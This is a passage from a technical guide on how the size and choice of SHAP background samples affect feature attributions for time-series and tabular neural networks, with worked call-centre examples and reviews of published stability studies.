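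*Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026) compared background sizes for a model of alkali-activated slag, a cement substitute. With 7 to 23 input features, KernelSHAP gave very similar overall attribution magnitudes and feature rankings for backgrounds of 50, 100, 150 and 200 samples. The test covered only global attributions, so it doesn't show that 50 samples are enough to explain a single prediction.

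The 1/√K rate also holds for a neural network, but the analyst has to estimate the standard deviation from the network's own single-reference attributions.

### Consecutive windows

Windows from a time series are seldom independent. If the analyst takes 100 consecutive windows, their values at lag 1 are 100 consecutive observations. At a call centre, where busy hours tend to follow busy hours, these could all come from one busy spell.

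The first-order autocorrelation $\rho$ is the correlation between neighbouring observations. In the simplest model of a persistent series, observations $k$ steps apart have correlation $\rho^k$. The variance of their mean then includes a covariance for every pair of observations:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma^2}{K}\left[1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{K}\right)\rho^k\right] \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{K}\cdot\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$$

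The factor $1-k/K$ is there because only $K-k$ pairs are $k$ steps apart. In a long sample it is close to 1 wherever $\rho^k$ is large enough to matter, and the remaining sum is a geometric series that comes to $\rho/(1-\rho)$. The effective size is the number of independent references that would give the same variance:

$$K_{\text{eff}} \approx K\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, 100 consecutive windows are equivalent to about 5.3 independent ones by the approximation, or 5.8 by the full sum. The standard error for lag 1 at the call centre is then about 0.5 instead of 0.12. Matching 100 independent references would take about 1,900 consecutive windows.

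Spacing the windows out takes much less computation. The table shows the effective size of 100 windows at different spacings, using the approximation with $\rho = 0.9$.

| Steps between windows | Correlation between neighbouring references | Effective size of 100 windows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.90 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 26 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 48 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 78 |
| 40 | 0.01 | 97 |

All five backgrounds require the same number of network runs. Drawing windows at random from a long series works about as well as spacing them out, since most of the chosen windows will be far apart. But neither approach can add information that the series lacks. A record of 1,000 hours with $\rho = 0.9$ determines the long-run mean only as well as about 53 independent hours would. Using all 1,000 hours removes the sampling error if the analyst wants attributions relative to those hours alone, but some error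 remains if they stand for a longer period.

The formula underestimates the background sample needed for series whose correlations fade more slowly than $\rho^k$, as stock volatility's tend to. For a network, the relevant autocorrelation is that of the single-reference attributions, which may differ from that of the inputs. The analyst can measure it by computing an attribution against each reference, putting the results in time order and calculating their autocorrelation.

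### A test on intensive-care data

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, measured these fluctuations for a three-layer neural network that predicted whether intensive-care patients died. Their tabular data covered 44,918 admissions. They drew 100 random backgrounds at each of six sizes, from 100 to 1,000 training rows, and used each background with DeepExplainer to explain the predictions for the same 13,476 held-out admissions.

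For age, the variance between backgrounds, summed over the explained admissions, was 153.31 with 100 references, 22.16 with 500 and 11.21 with 1,000. It fell 13.7-fold from 100 to 1,000 references, while a 1/K rate implies a tenfold fall. Across the 21 variables, the fall over the same range varied from about 5-fold for heart rate to 23-fold for sodium, with a median of 13-fold.

Much of the gap between 10 and 13.7 could be due to chance. If the attributions vary roughly normally between backgrounds and the true ratio is 10, the ratio of two variances estimated from 100 draws each usually falls between about 7 and 15. The results for heart rate and sodium lie outside that range. A possible reason for the heart rate result is that Yuan and colleagues measured the variance of absolute attributions. Taking absolute values hides some of the variation when an attribution changes sign between draws,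 which happens more often with small backgrounds. The variance summed over all variables halved from 500 to 1,000 references, as expected.

Yuan and colleagues also ranked the variables by their total absolute attribution, divided each ranking into quarters, and compared the rankings from different backgrounds. They used two scores, which both equal 1 for identical rankings. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, measures whether the same variables appear next to each other in the same order. The Jaccard index measures only whether the same variables appear in each quarter. It is the number of variables in both lists divided by the number in at least one of them.

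| | 100 references | 1,000 references |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU, average | 0.432 | 0.644 |
| BLEU, top quarter | 0.478 | 0.657 |
| BLEU, second quarter | 0.269 | 0.476 |
| BLEU, third quarter | 0.360 | 0.624 |
| BLEU, bottom quarter | 0.619 | 0.818 |
| Jaccard, average | 0.868 | 0.924 |

The Jaccard scores are high because variables rarely moved between quarters. In a quarter with five variables, exchanging one lowers the score from 1 to 0.67, so an average of 0.868 would correspond to one exchange in about 40% of comparisons, and 0.924 to one in about 23%. The exact order was much less stable, even with 1,000 references. Both scores were lowest in the second quarter, probably because variables of middling importance have similar totals and so change places easily.

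Yuan and colleagues recommend the largest background sample that the computing budget allows, and suggest timing a pilot run with 100 references to work out that size. They tested one dataset and one network and did not determine an optimal size.

### Small errors and changed rankings

Hwang and colleagues studied explanations of individual predictions, where rankings can be less stable. They used four tabular datasets on credit, income and diabetes, and five types of model, from decision trees to FT-Transformer, a transformer designed for tabular data. For each trained model, they drew five backgrounds of 100 rows with different random seeds. Each prediction therefore had five explanations, which made ten pairs to compare.

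The attributions changed little. Hwang and colleagues calculated the Euclidean distance between each pair of explanations and compared it with a threshold from a simulation that divided a fixed total among the features at random. Almost none of the distances exceeded the threshold. This standard is lenient because it only requires two runs on the same prediction to agree more closely than two random divisions would.

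The top three features changed far more often. For FT-Transformer with random backgrounds, two runs gave different sets of top three features in 24% of comparisons on the income data, 28% on German Credit, 30% on the diabetes data and 49% on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers. On Give Me Some Credit, the leading feature differed in 42.9% of run pairs, and for 68% of borrowers the five runs did not all give the same one. On German Credit and the diabetes data, the leading feature differed in only about 4% and 6% of pairs, so a result for one dataset does not reliably predict the result for another.

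A small error can reverse the order of two attributions that are close together. Let $g$ be the true gap between them and $s$ the standard error of the estimated gap. If the errors are normal, one run reverses the order with probability $p = \Phi(-g/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and two runs give different orders with probability $2p(1-p)$.

Suppose the call centre has the window (6, 7). Against the quiet population, lag 1 has an attribution of 1.2 and lag 2 has 0.9, a gap of 0.3. If the two lags vary independently among the references, $s$ is √(1.2² + 0.6²)/√K. With 25 references, $s$ is 0.27, and two analysts would disagree about the leading lag 23% of the time, compared with 2.5% for 100 references. For the earlier window (10, 8), where the gap is 2.4, even 25 references would almost always give the right order.

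An explanation can be unstable even when the prediction is confident. On Give Me Some Credit, several models' explanations varied more for confident predictions than for uncertain ones. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the attributions for confident predictions may be small and close together.

When they increased the background from 100 to 1,600 references for FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, the share of run pairs that disagreed on the top three features fell from 49% to 19%. Sixteen times as many references should reduce the standard error by a factor of four, but the disagreements fell by a factor of only 2.6. Almost a fifth of pairs still disagreed, even though the background was larger than the size SHAP's documentation describes as very good.

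### Variation from coalition sampling

Some of the variation that Hwang and colleagues measured may come from KernelSHAP's random choice of coalitions, which they could not fully control. German Credit has 16 features and therefore 65,536 coalitions, of which they sampled up to 1,024. Even when they used the whole training set as the background, which removed any variation from choosing references, the top three features changed in about 9% to 13% of run pairs for the two neural networks. This points to coalition sampling.

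For one German Credit applicant with a predicted 94% chance of being a bad risk, no two of the five runs gave the same top three features. The applicant's number of existing credits ranked from second to eleventh across the runs. This case was extreme; the typical applicant had three features that stayed in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

In Give Me Some Credit, the 42.9% disagreement about the leading feature comes from the backgrounds, not from coalition sampling. The dataset has only ten features, so 1,024 coalitions cover every possible subset.

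Both sources of error are likely to affect long windows. The closest case Hwang and colleagues tested is a heart-disease dataset with 278 features, which is also tabular. With 100 random references and 1,024 coalitions, the top-ranked feature for the neural networks differed in 36% to 38% of pairs of runs. A larger background alone might not fix this, because 1,024 coalitions are a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

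In KernelSHAP, using more references leaves less computing time for coalitions. In Hwang and colleagues' tests, explaining 9,000 borrowers with 1,024 coalitions and 100 references took about 24 hours on one graphics processor. SHAP's developers describe SamplingExplainer as a good alternative to KernelExplainer for large backgrounds. It adds features in random orders, pairs each order with a randomly drawn reference, and averages the features' contributions. A larger background therefore requires no extra model runs, but the analyst needs enough draws to cover both the orders and the references.

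### Clustered backgrounds

For a linear model, K-means can shrink the background without changing the SHAP attributions, provided each centre is the exact mean of its cluster and is weighted in proportion to the cluster's size. The weighted mean of the centres then equals the mean of the full background, so even a single centre gives the same attributions.

A nonlinear model also depends on how inputs vary together within each cluster, and the centres discard that information. For the gate $f = ab$, the baseline changes by the covariance of $a$ and $b$ within the clusters, as it did earlier when the mean replaced both references. Rerunning K-means with new random seeds does not reveal the error if it finds nearly the same centres each time.

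In Hwang and colleagues' tests on Give Me Some Credit, the average distance from the full-background result was 0.026 to 0.051 for K-means and 0.006 to 0.010 for random rows, depending on the model. The top three features from K-means differed from the full-background result by more than the threshold in 78% to 90% of comparisons. The figures for neural networks are less reliable because some of the compared runs implied different model outputs for the same borrower. The decision tree did not have this problem, and its figure was near the top of the 78% to 90% range.

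How the software weights the centres also matters. In these tests, KernelSHAP weighted them by cluster size, while another estimator, Permutation SHAP, weighted them equally. With equal weights, even the background mean can be wrong, and the result for a linear model is no longer exact.

Kernel thinning also condenses a background, by selecting real rows that together resemble the full dataset. On Give Me Some Credit, its average distance from the full-background result was 0.006 to 0.009, about the same as for random rows. The leading feature for FT-Transformer differed in 32.0% of run pairs, which is better than 42.9% but still a large share.

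For time series, averaging can also create sequences unlike any in the data. The mean of a window with a spike at lag 1 and another with a spike at lag 50 has two half-sized spikes. A centre built from many such windows may have no visible spike, and a network that responds to spikes could give a very different output for it than for the windows it replaces.

### What studies of sequence models have used

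The studies by Yuan and by Hwang and their colleagues both use tabular data, and there is less evidence for sequence models. In *GroupSegment-SHAP*, Kim and Park (2026) tested bidirectional LSTMs on four datasets covering human movement, electricity transformers, heart recordings and stock returns. They explained one test window from each dataset with ten different backgrounds and compared the resulting cell-level attribution maps. KernelSHAP was the most sensitive to the background. Kim and Park's own method, which treats groups of cells as players, was consistently stable.

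Kim and Park's test shows that the background can matter for an LSTM, but not how large the background should be. The test covers only four windows and does not compare background sizes. It also reduces each background to one mean per variable, so it doesn't show how quickly an average over separate reference sequences stabilizes. KernelSHAP's sensitivity may partly come from coalition sampling, since it had 12,000 cells as players for the heart recordings, whereas Kim and Park's method had about 32 groups.

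Background sizes vary widely between studies. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) used a single sequence, either all zeros or the training average, to save computation. Šarčević and Frid used 40 random windows for each training fold of their EEG study and warned that smaller backgrounds might give unstable values. Cortesi and colleagues used hundreds of windows with DeepSHAP but only 15 or 25 K-means centres with KernelSHAP.

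| | Model and input | Method | Background |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Papadeas and colleagues | Four classifiers, 150 to 4,767 time points | Shapley value sampling | 1 sequence |
| Šarčević and Frid | Convolutional network, 19 channels at 400 time points | DeepSHAP | 40 windows per fold |
| Cortesi and colleagues | Feed-forward and convolutional networks, 100 lags | DeepSHAP | 300 or 1,000 windows |
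| Cortesi and colleagues | LSTM, 100 lags | KernelSHAP | 15 or 25 centres |
| Cortesi and colleagues | Transformer, 100 lags | KernelSHAP | 15 centres |

Computation accounts for much of the difference. Cortesi and colleagues used 2,048 coalitions for the transformer, so explaining one window with 15 centres took 30,720 network runs. With 1,000 references, it would have taken about two million.

The ten most important lags in the transformer's lag profiles stayed the same when the calculation was repeated with a new random choice of coalitions and then with 4,096 coalitions. This is good evidence that 2,048 coalitions were enough for those profiles, but it does not show whether the background sample was adequate, because the background stayed fixed. Random error from the background may well be small in a profile that averages absolute attributions over 200 windows. The 15 centres are a bigger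 concern, because repeating the calculation with the same centres would reproduce any error they introduce.

In the EEG study, the number of people in the background sample may matter more than the number of windows, because successive two-second windows overlap by half a second and windows from the same person tend to be alike. Each fold's training set had about 100 people, so 40 windows drawn at random would come from only about a third of them.

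### Choosing a size

No single sample size works for every model, but an analyst can find a sufficient size by checking whether a particular conclusion still holds when the background sample changes. The procedure below assumes the analyst has already decided which population the sample should represent.

1. Write down the conclusion to test, such as "lag 1 has the largest attribution for this forecast" or "the last 24 hours account for most of the lag profile."
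2. Draw at least five backgrounds of 100 windows each. Spread the windows in each background over the whole period, so that they don't all come from the same few spells.
3. Explain the same windows with each background, and compare the ranks as well as the sizes of the attributions. With KernelSHAP, also repeat one background with new coalitions. If the results change as much as they do between backgrounds, increase the number of coalitions first.
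4. If the conclusion changes between runs, use four times as many references, which should halve the standard error. Repeat until the conclusion holds in every run at two successive sizes.
5. Report the final size along with the range of attributions and ranks across the runs.

The pilot runs also give a rough estimate of the required sample size. Suppose that with 100 references the gap between two lags is 0.10 and its standard deviation across runs is 0.13. For the gap to be three standard errors wide, the analyst needs about 100 × (3 × 0.13/0.10)² ≈ 1,500 references. Five runs give only a crude estimate of a standard deviation, so 1,500 is a starting point for the next round.

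With DeepSHAP, the analyst can store the attribution against each reference separately. Averaging these attributions over different random selections from one pool of 1,000 references then shows how much the results vary, without running the network again. If neighbouring references are correlated, the analyst should select whole blocks of consecutive references, because selecting them one at a time would make the attributions look more precise than they are.

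Sometimes two lags keep changing places at the largest size the analyst can afford. In that case, the analyst should report them as tied.

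## Which sequences should the background sample contain?

The background sample determines which other predictions SHAP compares the model's prediction with. For the same prediction, an analyst could sensibly ask why a patient's predicted risk is higher than the average patient's, or why it is higher than it was yesterday. The first question requires a sample of other patients, while the second requires only one reference sequence, the same patient's window from the day before.

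The table shows how the answer changes for the call-centre forecast of 8.4, which follows hours with 10 and 8 (all in hundreds of calls). Suppose the training windows average 7 at both lags.

| Background | Point of comparison | Baseline | Lag 1 | Lag 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All zeros | The forecast after two hours without calls | 0 | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| Training average (7, 7) | The forecast for an average window | 6.3 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
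| Random training windows | The average forecast over the training period | 6.3 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Windows that preceded long queues, mean (12, 11) | The average forecast ahead of long queues | 10.5 | −1.2 | −0.9 |
| The same hour on other Mondays, mean (9, 6) | The usual forecast for a Monday at that hour | 7.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The training average and the random windows give the same attributions only because the model is linear. With other Mondays as the background, the two lags contribute equally. Lag 1 has twice the coefficient of lag 2, but the last hour was only 1 above its usual Monday level, while the hour before it was 2 above.

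### The all-zero sequence

An all-zero reference needs no data and very little computation, and some software uses it by default. It suits inputs for which zero means nothing happened. In a flood model with hourly rainfall as input, for example, it shows which hours of rain raised the forecast above its level for a dry spell. Dry spells are common, so the comparison is realistic.

A background of zeros works in an example from Geada and colleagues, but they point out that this is because they already know what the model does, which analysts rarely do with a neural network. The model adds up its four inputs, which are 1, 2, 3 and 4. With zeros as the background, the attributions are 1, 2, 3 and 4, which is what each input adds to the sum. With 100 random points between 0 and 10 as the background, the baseline is 20.36 and the attributions are −3.85, −3.23, −2.34 and −0.93. Geada and colleagues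 find the second set less intuitive and a poor reflection of how the model works.

Standardising the data changes what an all-zero reference means, since zero then stands for an average value. At the call centre, the attribution of lag 1 is 6.0 with raw counts and 1.8 with standardised inputs. It would be wrong to describe the 1.8 as the effect of lag 1 "compared with no input", because the comparison is with average input.

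Zero is sometimes possible for one variable and impossible for another. In Naviglio and Lillo's financial data, a return of zero means that the price did not move, which happens often, but a signed volume of zero would mean a trade in which nobody bought or sold anything.

### Inputs that match their reference

With a single reference, an input whose value matches the reference always gets an attribution of zero, because swapping the two values changes nothing. Sarpong and Commey give the example of the product $x_1 x_2$ at the window (1, 1). With the reference (1, 0), $x_2$ gets all the credit and $x_1$ gets none, although the product depends equally on both.

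An all-zero reference can hide the most important part of a sequence. Suppose a network detects a pause between beats in a heart recording. The signal during the pause is zero, the same as the reference, so those time steps get no attribution. The attributions fall on the surrounding beats, even if the network relies on the pause.

An input is unlikely to match every sequence in a large background exactly, but in a linear model it still gets zero attribution if it equals the background mean, as lag 1 does against the busy period. In a nonlinear model, an input at the mean can get a nonzero attribution. For example, if $f(x) = x^2$ and the references are −1 and 1, an input of 0 gets an attribution of −1, because the prediction is 0 and the baseline is 1.

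A zero attribution is therefore poor evidence that a model ignores an input. The analyst can check whether it does by explaining the same window against background sequences that have a different value at that lag.

### The training average

A training average is the mean of the training windows at each time step. It is useful when the windows line up. If every window starts at midnight, the average shows a typical day, with its morning rise and evening fall. It also works for recordings that all begin at the same point in a gesture.

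In many datasets, the windows do not line up with each other. If each window contains the same wave but starts at a random point in the cycle, the peaks in some windows cancel the troughs in others when the windows are averaged. The average of $K$ such waves is a wave with about $0.89/\sqrt{K}$ times the original height. With 100 windows that is 9%, so the average is an almost flat line that looks like none of the training windows.

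A flat reference can make ordinary movement look exceptional. For example, a model might use $f = (x_1 - x_2)^2$ as a crude measure of volatility on a series that alternates between 1 and −1. Every window is either (1, −1) or (−1, 1), and the model outputs 4 for both. It outputs 0 for their average, (0, 0), so every window looks unusually volatile when the average is the reference.

Using that average as the background gives the window (1, −1) attributions of 2 and 2, so the window appears far more volatile than normal. Using the two real windows instead gives a baseline of 4 and makes both attributions zero. The second result is better because the window is exactly as volatile as every other window in the series.

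The same problem can arise with several variables. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) warn in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* that the mean state of a physical system may never occur, which they describe as common when there are many variables. A network has not been trained on such states, so its output for them may be a poor baseline.

### Zero and average backgrounds on five datasets

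Papadeas and colleagues compared the all-zero sequence with the training average on five datasets. These covered hand movements filmed as people drew or pointed a gun, gestures recorded by an accelerometer, electrical signals from eye movements, the brightness of stars observed by the Kepler telescope, and body positions during a weightlifting exercise. They explained four classifiers on each dataset, but only one, the convolutional network ResNet, was a deep network.

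The explanations were judged by replacing values at the time points with the largest attributions and measuring how much the classifier's output changed. This was done with several scores, which differ mainly in what replaces the original values. On most combinations of dataset and classifier, the choice of background made little difference to the scores.

ResNet on the Kepler data was an exception. The zero background scored higher when values were replaced with the mean of the whole dataset, the average background scored higher with a local mean, and the two were nearly equal with random noise. A separate score, which replaces values with those of a typical series from another class, also showed little difference between the backgrounds for most ways of segmenting the series.

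MiniRocket, a classifier that applies a linear model to features of the series, gave similarly mixed results on two datasets. On the gun gestures, zero did better on one family of scores and the average did better on another. On the weightlifting data, the average consistently did better on the score based on another class, but results on the other scores depended on the replacement values.

Papadeas and colleagues conclude that the average was the better choice where the differences were substantial. The Kepler result does not support this as a general rule, because the better background there depended on the scoring method. The two backgrounds can also give different explanations even when their scores are close, because the scores measure whether an explanation finds time points that affect the output, and many different sets of attributions can do that about equally well.

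The two backgrounds may also have been similar, because standardised series whose waves are out of step average close to zero at every time point. Real training windows would make a stronger comparison. Papadeas and colleagues tried a background of random training samples only in preliminary tests, where it scored slightly better than both single sequences but took much more computation.

### Random training windows

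When the background sample consists of random training windows, SHAP compares a prediction with the model's average prediction over the training period. This is a reasonable default when the analyst has no narrower comparison in mind. Each window is a sequence that occurred in the data, so waves and spikes keep their shape. Using the same windows for every explanation gives them all the same baseline and makes them easier to compare.

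When a series has a trend, the full training record is a poor background for explaining current forecasts. Suppose call volumes have grown for years, and a typical hour now brings 10 calls. For the window (10, 10), the model forecasts 9. Against the whole training record, which averages 7 calls an hour, the attributions are 1.8 for lag 1 and 0.9 for lag 2. Both hours look unusually busy, although they are ordinary for the current year. Against windows from the past year, which average 9.5, the attributions fall to 0.3 and 0.15, because most of the credit in the first explanation was for long-term growth.

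Old windows are the right choice if the question is about the trend itself. Higgs and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Mamalakis and colleagues, who trained a network to predict the average global temperature from a map of temperatures for the year. They explained its prediction for 2022 against three backgrounds:

- Against an input of 0°C everywhere, the attributions were spread over the tropics and subtropics, in line with the warmth they receive from the sun.
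- Against the average for 1850–1880, they were largest over land and the mid-latitude oceans, which had contributed most to the warming since then.
- Against a projected map for 2025, they were small everywhere, because the predictions for the two years were only 0.3°C apart.

An analyst who wants to know how 2022 differed from the pre-industrial climate needs the nineteenth-century maps as the background sample, but those maps would be a bad choice for explaining why 2022 differed from 2021.

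Random windows can also contain values that are not measurements. Some hospital records are short, so analysts fill the unused time steps with a padding value such as zero, and they may mark missing measurements with a code such as −999. SHAP copies these values into the composite windows as if they were ordinary data.

Suppose 20% of the references have a missing heart rate at some lag, and the rest average 80 beats per minute. If missing values are coded as 0, the background mean is 64. In a linear model, a patient with a normal heart rate of 80 then gets the attribution for a heart rate 16 beats above average. If missing values are coded as −999, the mean is about −136, and the same patient's attribution is for a heart rate about 216 beats above average.

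Padding creates a further problem for networks that skip a time step as unused only when every variable in it holds the padding value. If SHAP keeps one observed value in a step and fills the other variables with padding, the network processes the step and treats the padding as real measurements.

The simplest solution is to choose references with the same length and pattern of missing values as the window being explained. This removes the effect of whether a value was recorded, which may itself matter. Doctors order more tests for patients who worry them, so a network can learn from the presence of a test as well as its result. An analyst who wants to include that effect should keep the incomplete records and say that the attributions combine the effects of a test's presence and its result.

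### Windows with a particular class or outcome

When the background comes from one class, SHAP compares a case with members of that class. A hospital can use windows from patients who recovered as the background to see how a high-risk patient differs from them. A maintenance team can compare a machine that triggered an alarm with machines that were running normally.

The analyst must select windows by either the recorded outcome or the model's prediction. If the background is meant to represent low-risk patients, selecting by prediction would include a patient who died after the model predicted a low risk, while selecting by outcome would exclude them. Selecting by prediction gives more control over the baseline, which is the background's average prediction. Selecting by outcome gives a group that doctors would recognise, but its average prediction may be less extreme than expected if the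 model often makes mistakes.

Geada and colleagues generated references for which the model predicts a chosen target value. Their algorithm starts from the training points whose outputs are closest to the target, then searches for similar inputs whose outputs match it. They tested it on a model of Californian house prices, with the lowest price in the training data as the target.

Almost all the attributions were positive, since almost every feature of an ordinary house raises its price above the minimum. Explanations based on random training points, K-means centres and the full training set of 16,512 points closely resembled one another and differed markedly from this one. Geada and colleagues recommend a familiar reference point for non-technical readers, who can easily understand how much each feature adds to the price of the cheapest houses. But readers could still be misled when a house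 with fewer rooms than average gets a positive attribution for rooms because the cheapest houses have even fewer.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* tested whether people find such explanations clear. Its 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases from tabular datasets on fraud, credit, income and health. When the background contained only cases with a particular model output, the attributions were concentrated on few features but changed a lot after small changes to the input. The odds that a participant rated these explanations clear were 32% lower than average, and the odds for explanations using an all-zero baseline were 43% lower.

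Backgrounds generated by a search, which are closer to those of Geada and colleagues, did not have this problem. Participants rated them about as clear as the average explanation. With them, participants were more confident in their decisions than without an explanation but no more accurate, so a comparison that is easy to follow may persuade people without improving their decisions.

### Balanced classes

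In clinical data, one outcome is often much rarer than the other. In *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models with SHAP*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2022) proposed using equal numbers of patients from each class. They tested this on a network that predicted deaths in hospital from intensive-care data.

Balancing reduced the number of odd patterns in the plots of SHAP values. The top-ranked variables also distinguished patients who died from those who survived better than before. This helps to find clinically informative variables, but it is weaker evidence that the explanation reflects what the network does, since a variable can predict deaths well even if the network makes little use of it.

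Balancing the background changes the question in a way that is easy to calculate. Because an interventional attribution is an average over references, a background with a share $\pi$ of deaths gives

$$\phi_i = (1-\pi)\,\phi_i^{\text{survived}} + \pi\,\phi_i^{\text{died}}$$

where the two terms on the right are the attributions against each class alone. Suppose a blood-pressure reading adds 10 percentage points to a patient's risk compared with survivors, and subtracts 6 compared with patients who died. If 10% of the references died, its attribution is 8.4 points. In a balanced background it is 2.

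The first figure compares the patient with the hospital's actual mix of patients, and the second with an imaginary hospital where half the patients die. Neither is more correct. Reporting the attributions against each class separately is often clearer, because a single average doesn't show that the reading is worse than is typical for survivors but better than is typical for patients who died.

Liu and colleagues balanced the explained patients as well as the background. Balancing the explained patients affects an importance ranking for a different reason. The ranking averages attributions over these patients, so it depends on which ones the analyst includes.

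### Windows matched on season, regime or patient group

Matching removes differences that people already know about. Electricity demand on a January evening is high because it is cold and dark. A background of random windows from the whole year will give every January evening much the same explanation, while a background of other January evenings will show what was unusual about this one. Similarly, a doctor may already know that an older patient is at higher risk and want to know how the patient differs from others of the same age.

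A variable used for matching gets little or no credit. If all the references come from the same hour of the day as the input, the hour gets an attribution of exactly zero, however much the network uses it. This is why sex dropped out of the mortality explanation for the 74-year-old man. Matching is therefore a bad choice for checking whether a model treats groups differently. If a network gives older patients a higher risk purely because of their age, a background matched on age will hide that effect.

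Matching on groups also makes explanations jump at group boundaries. If a hospital uses one background for patients under 65 and another for everyone else, two nearly identical patients aged 64 and 65 can have very different explanations. Market regimes have the same problem, and analysts often disagree about when a regime began.

The more closely the background sequences resemble the window being explained, the more similar their predictions tend to be to the window's, and the smaller the total to divide among the inputs. In a linear model, every attribution approaches zero as the background mean approaches the window.

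### A chaotic system with three references

Higgs and colleagues tested very different references on one network trained to forecast Lorenz-63, a set of three equations that originated in a simplified model of convection. Its variables, $x$, $y$ and $z$, trace a butterfly-shaped path that circles one wing and then crosses unpredictably to the other. The network forecast the state a short time ahead from the current state with an $R^2$ of 0.9999, so a poor model is unlikely to explain the differences between the attributions.

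With the mean state as the reference, SHAP and integrated gradients gave similar results. The variable $y$ was the most important overall, and both methods treated the two wings roughly equally.

Higgs and colleagues then repeated the integrated-gradients calculation with an extreme state at the edge of the left wing as the baseline. The symmetry disappeared, and importance was close to zero near that edge and grew towards the right wing, where the values were furthest from the baseline. They conclude that a variable can appear important simply because its value is far from the baseline.

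Finally, they gave each state its own SHAP background, made up of real states within a fixed distance of it. Importance was now highest for $x$ and $y$ between the wings, where a small change can send the system to either side. The pattern resembled that of the model's gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each input. With a closely matched background, SHAP can therefore show where the forecast is sensitive to small changes rather than what is unusual about a state.

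The test clearly shows that the reference matters even when the model is nearly perfect, but it is limited as evidence about sequence models because the network read one state at a time, not a window of past states. The result for the extreme reference also comes from integrated gradients, and SHAP might have given somewhat different values.

### Is dependence on the reference a defect?

Geada and colleagues describe it as a disadvantage that SHAP attributions are comparisons with a background instead of with the "true" exclusion of a feature. Many users would agree, because they expect one answer when they ask which lags a network used, and SHAP can give a different one for every background.

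In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) made the more precise objection that there are many ways to turn a model into a game, and that these can produce very different attributions. The Shapley value is unique for a given game, but this uniqueness does not justify the choice of game.

"The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation" proposes Baseline Shapley, which fills in absent inputs from one explicit reference and has a uniqueness proof suited to explaining models. This settles how to calculate the attributions once the analyst has chosen a reference, but not which reference to choose.

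Merrick and Taly accept that different games give different results, but treat the reference as part of the question. They draw on psychological research finding that people explain an event by contrasting it with what they consider normal. In their procedure, the analyst asks a contrastive question, selects references to fit it, estimates the attributions, and interprets them as an answer to that question alone.

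Sarpong and Commey take the firmest position, calling dependence on the baseline correct behaviour. They consider it a failure only when researchers do not state which baseline they used, or when they present baseline-dependent attributions as canonical.

The disagreement is about whether "How much did lag 1 contribute to this forecast?" has an answer without a comparison. For a neural network it does not, because an input cannot truly be excluded to measure its effect. Even in the linear call-centre model, where the coefficient of 0.6 describes how the forecast responds to lag 1, dividing up a particular forecast requires a starting point. Sarpong and Commey are right that one should expect the attributions to change when the starting point changes.

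Their test is too lenient, though, as a standard for choosing a background, because the comparison should also be one that somebody has a reason to make. An analyst could fully disclose that the reference was the flat average of a thousand misaligned heartbeats, and the explanation would still compare a patient's heartbeat with a trace that looks like a stopped heart.

### What to disclose

Anyone with an interest in the result can choose a background that favours them. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues more generally that providers can choose among explanations. Readers therefore need to know which background the analyst used and why.

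Sarpong and Commey's reporting checklist asks for the reference or the distribution it came from, along with the number of samples. For a sequence model, a reader also needs to know:

- the dates the windows cover and the rule for selecting them;
- whether any zeros are in raw or standardised units;
- how the analyst handled padding and missing values;
- the baseline, in the same units as the prediction.

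Most of this information fits in a caption. For the Monday comparison at the call centre, the caption could read: "The attributions explain why the forecast was 840 calls instead of 720, the model's average forecast for the same hour on the previous 50 Mondays. Inputs are raw counts, and no values were missing."

If two backgrounds are equally reasonable, the analyst should report the attributions from both. At the call centre, lag 1 has an attribution of 0.6 against other Mondays and −1.2 against the windows that preceded long queues. A manager can tell from these two values that the last hour was busier than usual for a Monday, but not as busy as the hours that normally lead to long queues.

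## What happens when neighbouring time steps are correlated?

The composite windows that the interventional value function builds are often unlike any real data, even when the observed window and the reference sequence are both ordinary. Suppose a call centre's last six hourly volumes, in hundreds of calls with the latest first, were 10, 10, 9, 9, 8 and 8, and a reference sequence from a quiet night has 2, 2, 3, 3, 2 and 2. If the coalition keeps lags 1, 3 and 5, the network must forecast from 10, 2, 9, 3, 8 and 2, an hourly alternation between busy and quiet that no real call centre would show.

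Such splices can do harm because neighbouring steps are strongly correlated in most time series. If the steps were independent, any combination could occur.

### Jumps that never occur in the data

If a coalition keeps $s$ of $T$ lags at random, the input jumps between kept and replaced values $2s(T-s)/T$ times on average. For a window of 100 lags with half kept, that is 50 jumps. The Shapley formula gives every coalition size the same total weight, so the average over all sizes is about 33 jumps.

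The jumps at a splice are also larger than ordinary steps. If neighbouring values have correlation $\rho$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the change between them has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. At a splice the two values are unrelated, so the change has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. This is larger by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-\rho}$, which is about 3 for a correlation of 0.9 and 10 for a correlation of 0.99.

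Some splices break exact rules. If the window includes the hour of the day, a composite can run from 2 p.m. to 3 a.m. to 4 p.m. If it includes both hourly rainfall and a running 24-hour total, the total may not match the sum of the hourly values. *RelShap* counted violations of this kind in tabular data, such as a 35-year-old loan applicant whose life stage is "older". On average across its datasets, 64% to 74% of coalitions broke at least one rule that held throughout the data, depending on how the algorithm sampled the coalitions.

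DeepSHAP never runs the network on a splice, but it approximates attributions that are defined using splices, so it has the same problem. Expected gradients evaluates the network's gradients at blends of two real windows, the reference and the one being explained. These blends have no sudden jumps, but they can still be unlike any window in the data.

### Why the output on a splice is unreliable

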